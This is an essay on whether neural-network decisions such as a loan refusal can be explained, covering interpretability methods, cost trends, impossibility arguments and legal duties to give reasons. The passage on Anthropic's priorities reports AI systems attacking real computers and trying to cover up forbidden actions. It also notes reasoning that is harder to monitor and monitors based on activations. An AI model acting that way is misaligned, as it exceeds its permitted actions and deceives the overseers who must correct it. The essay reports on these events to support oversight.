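The last row is closest to Steve's question. The model saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right answer, and then one with the mark beside a wrong answer. If it chose the wrong answer, the description had to show whether the mark caused the choice. Neither more training nor several improvements to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study in which several tools for reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

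That is a serious weakness, but it matters less for Steve than it may seem to. The researchers found the right answer by running the model with and without the hint. An auditor can do the same with Steve's debts, which takes far less computation than training two extra language models.

They did make the describing model's checkable claims substantially more accurate by rewarding true statements about the text and penalising false ones during the last 50 rounds of training. When they did this throughout training, though, the descriptions became vague. A model can avoid false statements by saying very little, so accuracy alone isn't a good standard for an explanation.

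### Were the neurons readable all along?

Both of these methods train new networks because researchers believed that a language model's own neurons were mostly unreadable. Nick Cammarata helped establish that belief and now thinks it was wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls an automated study at OpenAI in 2023 that found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In the same year, a study at Anthropic scored how well a person could interpret neurons in a small model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

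Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of the units in a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related functions, and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He blames much of the earlier failure on poor tools. For example, one neuron that responds to the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated texts, because the tool looked only at the preceding words. Researchers then noticed that the next word in many of those texts was "boat".

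The models and the measures both changed between the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures, so the rise doesn't measure progress on a single task. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on what counts as one function. Knowing what each neuron responds to also doesn't tell us how thousands of them combined to refuse Steve. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs. The same post reports that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, an encouraging sign that neurons specialise.

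If a model's neurons are usable as they are, some of the work of explaining it is unnecessary, since nobody has to train a second network to read the first. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this on open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They picked neurons by what activated each one and what it added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

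### What failed attempts show

The more likely an attempt at explanation was to succeed if success was possible, the more strongly its failure suggests that people with better tools or more money would also fail.

Suppose we give a probability p to the idea that an affordable method exists. If one does, each attempt has a chance q of finding it. After n independent failures, the probability that such a method exists is

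p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p].

Suppose p is one half. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, ten failures lower the probability to 26 per cent. If the attempts were thorough enough to have a 50 per cent chance each, ten failures lower it to about 0.1 per cent. If all ten used the same method and were bound to succeed or fail together, they count as only one attempt, and if that attempt had a 10 per cent chance, the probability is still 47 per cent.

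The research on neurons shows why that last case matters. Several studies seemed to agree that neurons were unreadable, but if Cammarata is right, they shared the same faults. Researchers then moved towards breaking networks down into features, so fewer were left to discover any mistake. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has more than 20 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups, so the unsolved problems clearly aren't limited to one laboratory. But people in different laboratories can still share tools and assumptions.

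Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that nobody could ever explain a network. "Ever" includes methods that nobody has thought of and budgets that nobody has, so even if a method exists, each attempt so far had only a tiny chance of finding it. If that chance was one in a thousand, ten failures would lower the probability that an explanation is possible from 50 per cent to 49.75 per cent. Success may still be unlikely, but proving that an explanation is impossible in principle requires an argument about the network or about computation, such as the NP-hardness results for finding circuits.

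A single success is more decisive. The Dallas graph refutes the claim that nobody can ever trace a language model's internal steps, but a lender may still be right that its analysts can't do this for every refusal at a price it can afford.

### Complete explanation or useful explanation?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying for a complete account. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an April 2025 essay that interpretability was in a race with the growing power of AI and could still advance fast enough. He set the company a goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. The following month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the search for mechanisms misguided. They argued that it had produced little of practical use in years of work, and that AI models, like other complex systems, may not reduce to parts and steps that people can understand.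 They wanted researchers to start instead with large-scale patterns in a model's activity.

Hendrycks and Hiscott were right to count the poor return on past work as evidence about how much effort explanation takes. The point about complexity is weaker, because it may well be true of a whole model without being true of one decision. The Dallas graph explains one decision in terms of parts and steps.

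In late 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team would choose problems that suit its skills and matter for making advanced AI go well, and would measure its progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. That work helped with a particular safety test and didn't need a full account of the model.

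Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of detail.

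A team may drop a goal because it is too hard or because something else has become more urgent, and only the first reason is evidence of difficulty. Lindsey gives both reasons. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. But much of Lindsey's post is about urgency. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to know what led to those actions. They also expect to learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on translated activations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line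 of defence.

So the change of priorities is moderate evidence that one of the world's best-equipped teams can't produce a complete account of a large model in the next year or two. Much of the team's work is now explaining particular decisions, so the change isn't evidence that it has given up on those. The change also doesn't contradict Amodei's 2027 goal of detecting problems, which doesn't require a complete account.

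### Will explanation get cheaper?

Practical limits in AI can change quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test) has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, bases the estimate on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill.

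If the $1,200 explanation followed this trend, it would cost $92 after one year, $7 after two and 55 cents after three. But the decline in the price of a given score slows over time, from a rate of about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

A better reason to doubt that explanation will follow the curve is that the $1,200 was entirely for analysts' time, and their wages aren't falling 13-fold a year. The price can fall only if AI does their work, such as reading the graphs and grouping the features. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI might help with this, and Cammarata now recommends having AI agents run experiments on neurons in large numbers. But somebody still has to check whether the agents' explanations are faithful. If an AI explains a refusal for $1 and a person spends an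 hour checking it, the explanation costs $101. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article made a similar point about AI work in general, and expected the "price of trust" to fall much more slowly than the price of thought.

The models people want explained also keep changing. The curve shows the price of a fixed level of performance, but a lender may replace its model with a larger one every year. Suppose models grow fivefold a year and the work of explaining them grows in proportion to their size. If the price of computing falls 13-fold a year, explanation becomes only 2.6 times cheaper each year. If the work instead grows with the square of the model's size, it increases 25-fold a year, and explanation becomes almost twice as expensive each year.

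The model that rejected Steve's application won't grow, so if the lender keeps its weights and his application, the cost of explaining that decision can only fall as tools improve. Police have solved old crimes similarly, by keeping samples until DNA testing became good enough.

Better methods can also lower the cost of explanation even if computing gets no cheaper. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. To do this, it averages, over many positions in many texts, how much a small change in an activation would affect later ones. The original version counted all positions equally, although some give very noisy results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate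 steps in a model's reasoning. It is no more complicated to use, so researchers can swap it in for the original.

### Price and permission

None of these savings helps people who don't have access to a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their tool for several open models, so anyone with enough computing power can apply it to those. Nobody outside Anthropic can apply it to Claude without the company's permission, however much they spend on computing, because the tool needs the model's activations.

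However, the company can change this by deciding to. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have. If the company carries out the plan, those evaluators will be able to investigate things they couldn't before, without any improvement in tools or fall in prices.

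Steve's lender may therefore be wrong about why it can't explain the refusal. If it rents the model, it should ask the vendor for a quote. The vendor might quote $300 for three hours of its own staff's time, and Steve and the lender could then argue about who should pay. If the vendor refuses at any price, the lender should tell Steve that the vendor won't allow an explanation, not that one would cost too much.

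## Where arguments slide from one grade to another

A slide is a step from evidence for one grade of impossibility to a conclusion about another. Suppose the vendor's price is more than Steve's lender can afford, so the lender tells Steve that nobody can know why the model refused him. The price doesn't support that conclusion. Slides are easy to miss because the word "impossible" stays the same while the agent, the target or the standard changes. They also happen in the other direction, when someone shows that an explanation is possible in principle and concludes that Steve can have one.

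### Six slides towards "impossible"

| What the argument supports | What it concludes | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| No short rule matches the lender's model exactly | No short rule tells Steve anything reliable | How often would the best short rule be wrong, and by how much? |
| Nobody can take in the whole model | Nobody can explain Steve's refusal | How much of the model does Steve need? |
| Some refusals have no short explanation | No refusal has one | What share of refusals are like those? |
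| A person with a pencil can't follow the model | Nobody can | What could she do with a computer or an AI assistant? |
| No fast method works on every possible network | No fast method works on the lender's | Does the lender's network resemble the hard cases? |
| Nobody has explained a decision like this | Nobody could | Did a theorem stop them, or a missing tool? |

The slide in the top row is easy to make because exactness sounds like a minimum requirement. Yampolskiy's objection that a precise report of a network is "just a copy" of it is fair, but a slightly imprecise report may be far shorter. With Rao's grid method, for example, doubling the permitted error for a function with ten inputs divides the length of the description by 2^10, or about 1,000. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone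 also has to choose how to measure precision. For Steve, the measure might be the share of decisions a rule gets right or the number of dollars by which it misses his debt limit.

Arguments often slide from the worst case to the usual case by starting from a theorem that every program for some problem is very slow on infinitely many inputs. Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, write that people might view this as "plausible evidence" that programs will also do badly on the inputs they meet in practice. But the slow inputs might all be enormous or strange, so they wanted to prove the practical claim for at least one problem.

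### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Several of these slides occur together in an argument by Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. It concerns expert systems, which are programs made of IF-THEN rules such as "if debts exceed half of income, refuse". In the 1980s, engineers wrote these rules after interviewing experts. Cheng argues by contradiction:

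1. Suppose someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that completely describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History shows that expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

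The second step requires a complete account of the model on every input, so the argument could at most rule out accounts of that kind. Cheng accepts this, and says that interpretability research can still build "local causal understanding". Someone who cites the paper to show that nobody can explain Steve's refusal is applying a claim about the whole model to one decision, which Cheng doesn't do.

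The main fault is that "expert system" changes its meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it means any set of readable rules, whoever or whatever produced it, but in step 4 it means the systems that people have built. Step 4 is, as Cheng says, a "historical fact", but the conclusion needs a premise about all possible sets of rules, including those nobody has written. The same reasoning would imply that no set of weights could let a model hold a conversation, because no engineer ever managed to write one by hand. Such weights exist because training produced them.

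Mathematicians can also show that some rule sets are as strong as the networks they describe. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every network built from units like those in the loan examples, with no loops, has an exactly equivalent tree of rules. Each path through the tree states which units are on, and ends in a weighted sum. For the small loan network, with income i and debt d in tens of thousands of dollars, the tree has four endpoints:

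| Income above $50,000? | Debt above half of income? | Score (the lender refuses above 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 2d − i |
| Yes | No | 15 − 3i |
| Yes | Yes | 2d − 4i + 15 |

The tree is a set of IF-THEN rules that people can read, and it makes exactly the same decisions as the network. The larger loan network's tree could have up to 2^3000 endpoints, although many combinations of units can never occur. The paper acknowledges that finding and storing all the pieces is a challenge.

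Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove a similar theorem for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*. Their theorem covers transformers that sort texts into two classes and calculate with a number of digits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. For each such transformer, there is a single sentence of logic that gives the same answer on texts of every length. The sentence can use the phrases "for every position", "for some position" and "for at least half of the positions". For example, the sentence "at least half of the letters are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a" recognises a row of a's followed by an equal number of b's.

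Merrill and Sabharwal say that their result also holds for a model that predicts the next token, but that their proof fails once the model reads its own output back. This gap doesn't help Cheng much, because a computer could apply the same rules again after each token, just as expert systems apply their rules repeatedly. A better defence is that nobody could read the rules. The sentence for a commercial language model would presumably be enormous, and its parts might not correspond to anything with a name. But then the obstacle is the length and vocabulary of the rules, and the argument no longer depends on the history of expert systems.

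### From "in practice" to "in principle"

Cheng anticipates the reply that there are just too many rules, and answers it with the story of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the wear on his blade and much else, all of which affect one another. Cheng first writes that "in theory, human language can describe any phenomenon" if the manual is thick enough, but that writing such a manual is "impossible in practice". Soon afterwards, Cheng calls complete verbalization "impossible in principle".

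According to Cheng, the sociologist Harry Collins took the milder view that physics could fully explain riding a bicycle, but that people can't calculate fast enough to use the rules as they ride. Cheng objects that engineers spent decades trying to write down what experts know, so lack of effort can't explain their failure. That may be true, but they might still have lacked the right method. Cheng moves from the fact that nobody has written this knowledge down to the claim that nobody could.

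Cheng's other reason is that skills are continuous while language is discrete, so rules can't capture variables that all depend on one another. But finite strings of symbols can describe continuous things. The equation x² + y² = 1 describes every point on a circle, including how x and y depend on each other. Cheng mentions researchers who describe skilled movement with differential equations, which are also finite strings of symbols. And a language model running on a computer isn't continuous, since the computer rounds every number.

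Cheng also argues that AI can't help. A language model can't fully explain itself, because Gödel showed that a formal system can't fully describe itself from within. A larger model could explain it, but then someone would have to explain the larger model. And a person working with an AI would have the limits of both.

The argument that a system cannot fully explain itself misreads Gödel's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove, not what it can describe. Programmers can write short programs that print their own complete code. An auditor can also use a larger model to explain a smaller one without first explaining the larger model, because she can test its explanations on made-up applicants. Astronomers likewise explained eclipses without being able to explain how their own brains worked.

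Cheng concludes that the valuable part of a model and the unexplainable part are the same. But even if no set of rules could cover everything a model does, the part left over might include its mistakes.

### A better argument from size

A more convincing argument starts from how much people can read and leaves out expert systems. A complete and exact set of rules for a large language model would be longer than anyone could take in.

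A model with eight billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits. If an exact account of its behaviour needed only 1 per cent of that, it would run to about 32 million words at 40 bits a word. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need slightly more than a year to finish it. Nobody has proved that an exact account must be that long, though it's easy to believe.

The failure of expert systems supports this argument only a little. Engineers got the systems' rules from experts, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi had already pointed out that "we know more than we can tell". A program that extracts rules from a network's weights doesn't depend on what an expert can put into words.

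Even a short set of rules might be unreadable if people couldn't understand the concepts it used. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it matters to what a model does but nobody could ever understand it, however good the translation. They state the opposite view as a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people with enough time, good explanations and the right tools could understand everything important about a model's behaviour. Its weak form is that they could understand most of it. They offer no argument for either form, and invite others to prove or refute them. An alien concept would support Cheng's case, but it would be hard to tell one from a concept that nobody has translated yet.

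If this argument works, it shows a practical limit on what people can read, and only for complete accounts. Steve needs only one path through the larger loan network's tree of rules, which has at most 3,000 on-or-off conditions and one weighted sum. That may still be too much for him, but an auditor's computer can handle it easily.

### Wolfram's argument from irreducibility

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram bases another argument on computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no method finds out how it ends faster than going through the steps. Adding 3 a million times is reducible, because we can multiply instead.

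Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule determines its next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule gives a result for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some produce patterns so intricate that Wolfram thinks nobody can predict them without running the rule.

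To see what training does, Wolfram built grids in which each cell follows one of two such rules. A program changed the rule at one random place at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. One goal was a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps. The program succeeded, but most of its solutions were complicated, with no recognisable mechanism. Wolfram concludes that machine learning picks out irreducible processes that happen to give the right results, so we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does, although we can trace every step.

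Wolfram hasn't shown that trained networks are irreducible. His evidence is that some very small models look complicated, and he writes only of "what we can expect to be" irreducible processes. Appearance is a poor guide to irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, knew of a proof of irreducibility for only one of the 256 types of automaton, rule 110. Wolfram also found a neat solution to the 50-step task that uses the second rule at a single well-chosen place, so the task didn't require a complicated process, even though training usually found one.

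It is also unclear how the idea applies to a network with only three layers, which has no long computation to shorten. The larger loan network has exact shortcuts, such as the single weighted sum that gives Steve's score. Wolfram allows for such shortcuts, since he holds that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", though these may not be where we want them.

Networks that feed their outputs back in are a closer match. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), which proposes using neural networks to model the brain, cites a proof that such networks are unpredictable. The paper says that there is "likely no shortcut" for neural networks in general and that no mathematical model offers one "to date". Dropping "likely" and "to date" turns a report on present knowledge into a claim about what is possible.

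### Predictable patches in unpredictable systems

Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that the pessimistic conclusion assumes we want infinite precision. They took the 256 automata and tried to group neighbouring cells into blocks that follow a rule of their own. A grouping counted as a success if running the automaton and then grouping the cells gave the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the new rule. They found such a grouping for 240 of the 256.

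Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if we group the cells in threes and call a block black only when all three of its cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128. Under that rule, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now, so a black patch loses one block from each end at every step. A patch 21 blocks wide disappears after 11 steps of rule 128, or 33 of rule 146. We can predict this without knowing what the rest of the pattern does.

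This is encouraging but doesn't refute Wolfram, because nobody had proved that rule 146 was irreducible. For rule 110, where there was a proof, they found only a trivial simple description, in which all the blocks are the same colour after the first step. They also failed to group the cells of 16 automata, and wrote that they didn't know whether the cause was limited computing power or "something deeper". That is a good way to report a failure, because it leaves open whether anyone else could succeed.

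### No shortcut beforehand, an explanation afterwards

Even a proof that a network is irreducible would be a result about prediction. Whether it also ruled out explanation would depend on how closely prediction and explanation are connected. According to Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that the two have the same logical form. For example, we can use the laws of mechanics and a cannonball's launch speed and angle to predict its path beforehand or explain it afterwards. They held that a fully adequate explanation of an event would have let us predict it if we had had the explanation in time.

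Critics soon attacked this view. In 1959, Michael Scriven argued that evolutionary biology explains without predicting, and Norwood Russell Hanson argued that quantum mechanics explains single events it can't predict. We can also predict without explaining. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of rain but doesn't explain it. By the late 1960s, most philosophers had given up the idea that every explanation could serve as a prediction and every prediction as an explanation.

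Irreducibility is a milder obstacle than the ones these critics had in mind. We can still predict the outcome of an irreducible process by running it, but no faster than the process itself. Once it has run, we also have a record of it.

Suppose a lender's program refuses anyone who owes more than $50,000. For everyone else, it turns the application into a row of cells, runs rule 110 for a million steps, and refuses if a certain cell ends up black. If Steve owes $60,000, one sentence fully explains his refusal, even though the program contains an irreducible process. If he owes $30,000, an auditor can trace the black cell back to the three cells that determined it, then to the cells that determined those, and so on. The trace could include a trillion cells, and there may be no shorter account of why the cell turned black. Wolfram's pessimism would be justified for that refusal. But the auditor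 could change one entry on the application, run the program again, and tell Steve whether that entry made the difference.

Douglas argues that a scientific explanation should help us make new predictions and is suspect if it doesn't, but does not want to bring back the old view. These predictions can be about the past, as long as the person making them doesn't yet know the answer. An auditor who thinks she can explain the lender's refusals could therefore test herself by predicting the decisions on old applications before looking them up.

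### "All the weights are visible"

Arguing from what is possible in principle to what is possible in practice is as much of a mistake as sliding towards "impossible". For example, someone might point out that the lender has the network's weights, that the program is deterministic and that a computer can print every step, and then conclude that the lender can explain the refusal to Steve.

In *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, the computer scientist Lee gives a comparison credited to the philosopher John Searle. If everything that happens follows from the laws of physics, someone could in principle explain the war in Ukraine through the interactions of protons and electrons, but nobody would find that explanation useful. Lee expects that a badly written transparency rule would lead banks to offer customers a file of several gigabytes listing all the arithmetic behind a loan decision. Printed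 at 50 multiplications to a page, the arithmetic for the larger loan network would fill about 42,000 pages.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls such a record the "straightforward explanation" of a network. It is a valid explanation, because it gives the causes inside the model and we can test it, but it isn't a good one, partly because it treats every input separately. Stacey would learn nothing about her own application from Steve's 42,000 pages unless she could find the pattern in them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this a reversal of ordinary science, because physicists observe the world and look for the mathematics behind it, whereas people who study neural networks already have the mathematics and have to run experiments to understand it.

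Determinism doesn't help much either. It lets an auditor repeat a decision, because the same input always gives the same output, but it doesn't shorten the reasons for that decision. Rule 110 is deterministic and takes one line to write down, yet it is computationally irreducible.

The theorems that count against Cheng can also lead to this slide. People can read trees of rules, and every network of a certain kind is equivalent to one, but that doesn't mean people can read the network, because the tree may be too big. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* is more careful with the proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm. It treats the proof as a recipe for using the chosen algorithm to control a network, which it says is always possible in principle but "might not always be feasible in practice". When someone says that a decision is explainable because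 everything is on file, it helps to ask how long it would take Steve, or someone working for him, to get an answer out of the file.

Lee's comparison shows that a list of particle interactions is a useless explanation of a war, but historians still explain wars in terms of governments, armies and what people wanted. The arithmetic inside a network is also a useless explanation, but that doesn't mean every other description of the network is useless. For example, people can follow the graph that traced a language model's path from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

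Lee is less hopeful. Lee suggests that when people decide by quick intuition, the only true explanation may be that millions of neurons fired, and that neural networks seem more like intuition than step-by-step reasoning. Lee also reports writing such programs and having "no clue" how they reached their decisions. This is good evidence that writing the program isn't enough to understand it, but it is little evidence about what someone could learn by experimenting on the trained network.

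### When the move is legitimate

Some arguments from one grade to another are sound. If no one-line rule matches the lender's model exactly, the lender can't buy one at any price. This follows because both claims are about the same model and require an exact match.

A theorem about how quickly a problem gets harder as its inputs grow doesn't by itself show that the problem is infeasible at a particular size. Suppose someone proves that solving a problem takes at least 1.001^n steps for inputs of length n. This lower bound grows exponentially, but for an input of 610 symbols it is still less than two steps. For 100,000 symbols it is more than 10^43.

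Stockmeyer and Meyer closed this gap for one problem. They chose a logical language for making statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them, and asked how large an electronic circuit would have to be to tell which statements are true. They measured the circuit's size in gates, each of which combines two bits into one. They had to count gates as well as time, because a big enough machine could store a table of all the answers. They proved that a circuit that handles every statement of up to 610 symbols needs more than 10^125 gates. They estimated that the known universe has room for at most 10^125 protons, so the circuit wouldn't fit even if each gate were the size of a proton.

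This is a legitimate move from mathematics to what anyone can build. The proof covers every possible circuit, applies at a stated size, and doesn't depend on the conjecture that P and NP differ. It also extends to circuits that use random choices and are right only two-thirds of the time, for statements of 614 symbols. But it concerns a machine that can handle all the statements, and many single statements, such as "5 = 5", are easy.

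No one has a bound like this for explaining neural networks. When Stockmeyer and Meyer published their proof in a journal in 2002, the best lower bounds for problems in NP were about three gates for each bit of input. For the larger loan network, which takes up 34 million bits, that would be about 100 million gates, far fewer than a phone's processor has. So the claim that finding the smallest circuit in such a network is infeasible relies on the conjecture about P and NP and on a guess that the network is one of the hard cases.

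Inferring something about most decisions from some of them can be sound if the cases are a random sample. Suppose an auditor picks 300 of the lender's refusals at random, and her method explains none of them. If the method worked on at least 1 per cent of refusals, the chance of it failing on all 300 would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. She can reasonably conclude that the method works on very few of the lender's refusals. If she had picked the 300 strangest refusals instead, she would have learned almost nothing about the rest.

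Moving from "in principle" to "in practice" is sound when someone has counted the steps the computation takes. The auditor knows that her laptop needs only minutes to test a thousand values for each entry on Steve's form, so she can promise to tell him today whether any of those single changes would have got him the loan. Access to the model's weights alone wouldn't justify that promise.

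## Judging "we cannot explain it" when the law asks for reasons

Suppose Steve sues his lender for failing to give reasons, and the lender pleads that nobody could have given them. The judge needs to know which kind of impossibility the lender means. If nobody could ever meet the duty, punishing people for breaching it achieves nothing, and lawmakers should replace it with one that someone can meet. If meeting it is only expensive, the duty can stand, and the question is who should pay.

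### Impossible, impracticable and merely expensive

Contract law already separates these cases. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), an English court excused the owners of a music hall from letting it for concerts because it had burnt down. American courts later excused people whose promises had become impracticable, meaning possible only at an extreme and unreasonable cost. In *Mineral Park v Howard* (1916), builders had promised to take all the gravel for a bridge from one owner's land. Much of it turned out to be under water and would have cost ten or twelve times the usual amount to dig out, so the California Supreme Court excused them from taking that part.

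A smaller increase in cost isn't enough. When the Suez Canal closed in 1956, a ship carrying wheat from Texas to Iran had to sail round Africa, which added about 14 per cent to the price of the voyage. The shipowner wanted extra payment, but a US appeals court held that the longer voyage was not impracticable.

Two other rules of contract law bear on Steve's case. The law may excuse people from a promise that nobody could keep, but usually not from one that only they can't keep. People also can't rely on an obstacle they created themselves, so the owners of the music hall would have lost if they had started the fire. These rules apply to promises, and a lender can't simply use them as a defence to a statutory duty, but they are still a good guide to what is fair. A lender that chose an opaque model when it could have bought a clear one helped create the obstacle.

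### What a legal explanation has to contain

Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, wrote for a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They looked at what US law expects when people have to explain their decisions, and found that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
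- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

For the small loan network, all three questions have short answers. The factors were Steve's debts and income. He would have got the loan if he had owed $25,000. Stacey owes $30,000 too, but she earns $60,000, which raises her limit to $50,000.

None of these answers describes the flow of numbers through the network. Doshi-Velez and Kortz point out that courts don't ask human witnesses about the signals in their neurons either. An auditor can get the answers by changing the inputs and running the model again, without the vendor having to reveal how the model works. The group concluded that this level of explanation is generally feasible but "may sometimes be practically onerous".

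Much of the burden comes from translating a system's inputs into terms people use. A self-driving car receives sensor readings, but a court wants to know about pedestrians and street signs. Engineers can train a system to recognise such terms if they know in advance which ones will matter, but often they find out only later, in a lawsuit. A lender that never recorded anyone's age will struggle to show that its model didn't infer age from shopping habits and use it. The group therefore wanted companies to collect sensitive facts to check their systems, and regulators to stop them from using those facts for anything else.

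Some of this has become easier since 2017. Suppose a court asks whether a lender's model penalised people who care for relatives, but nobody had thought to record which applicants did. A language model can now read 10,000 old applications and mark the ones that mention caring for a relative, and an auditor can check a sample of the results.

Other parts have become harder. Many systems now read free text, where one change can require others. If Steve's letter mentions his wife's salary, an auditor can't make him single by editing one word. The popular scoring tools have also done worse than people hoped. Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP was often little better than guessing for predicting the effect of a change. So the group's optimism has held up better for explanations that come from rerunning the model than for those based on scores.

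### Do some rules demand the impossible?

Rao argues that some regulations require something mathematically impossible. According to Rao's regulatory theorem, no framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations all at once. The proof assumes a limit on how complex an explanation people can understand. If capabilities are unrestricted, some model will exceed that limit, so by the complexity gap theorem any understandable explanation of it is wrong for at least one input. Rao then concludes that the error "becomes non-negligible" as the model gets more complex.

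That step doesn't follow, because Rao's lower bound on the error is the smallest possible difference between two outputs, which doesn't depend on how complex the model is. If a model gives credit scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, the bound is 0.001 whether the model is slightly or a billion times too complex for people.

The proof also equates capability with complexity, but the list of coin tosses was complex and useless, and the program that taught itself Go was capable despite being short.

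A law that required a one-page rule matching every decision of every model anyone might build would demand the impossible, and Rao is right that "full explainability", taken literally, would too. Rao suggests that lawmakers could limit model complexity, accept a stated amount of error, or stop requiring explanations that people can understand. Rao also recommends setting requirements for each purpose, so that an explanation has to cover only the relevant inputs. Someone who wants to know about one refusal needs only an explanation of this kind.

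Rao's leading example is Article 13 of the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the article requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as Steve's lender. Rao reads the article as requiring explanations that let users interpret a system's output while the system stays accurate, and calls these two requirements "potentially contradictory". But the article does not require a short copy of the model that matches it on every input. The Act's accuracy requirement, in Article 15, is about how well the system does its job, whereas Rao's theorem is about how well an explanation matches the system.

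A vendor could meet much of what both articles require by telling the lender what a score means, how often it is wrong and for which applicants it is unreliable. This may be expensive for some vendors, but the theorem doesn't make it impossible.

### European law in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises case C-203/22, the leading judgment on what this phrase means. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was good.

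An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving her the information, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. A second court then had to decide what the company should hand over. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the Vienna court thought she should receive at least the data, the mathematical formula behind her score and the values that went into it.

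The Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It added that a suitable way could be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step isn't enough.

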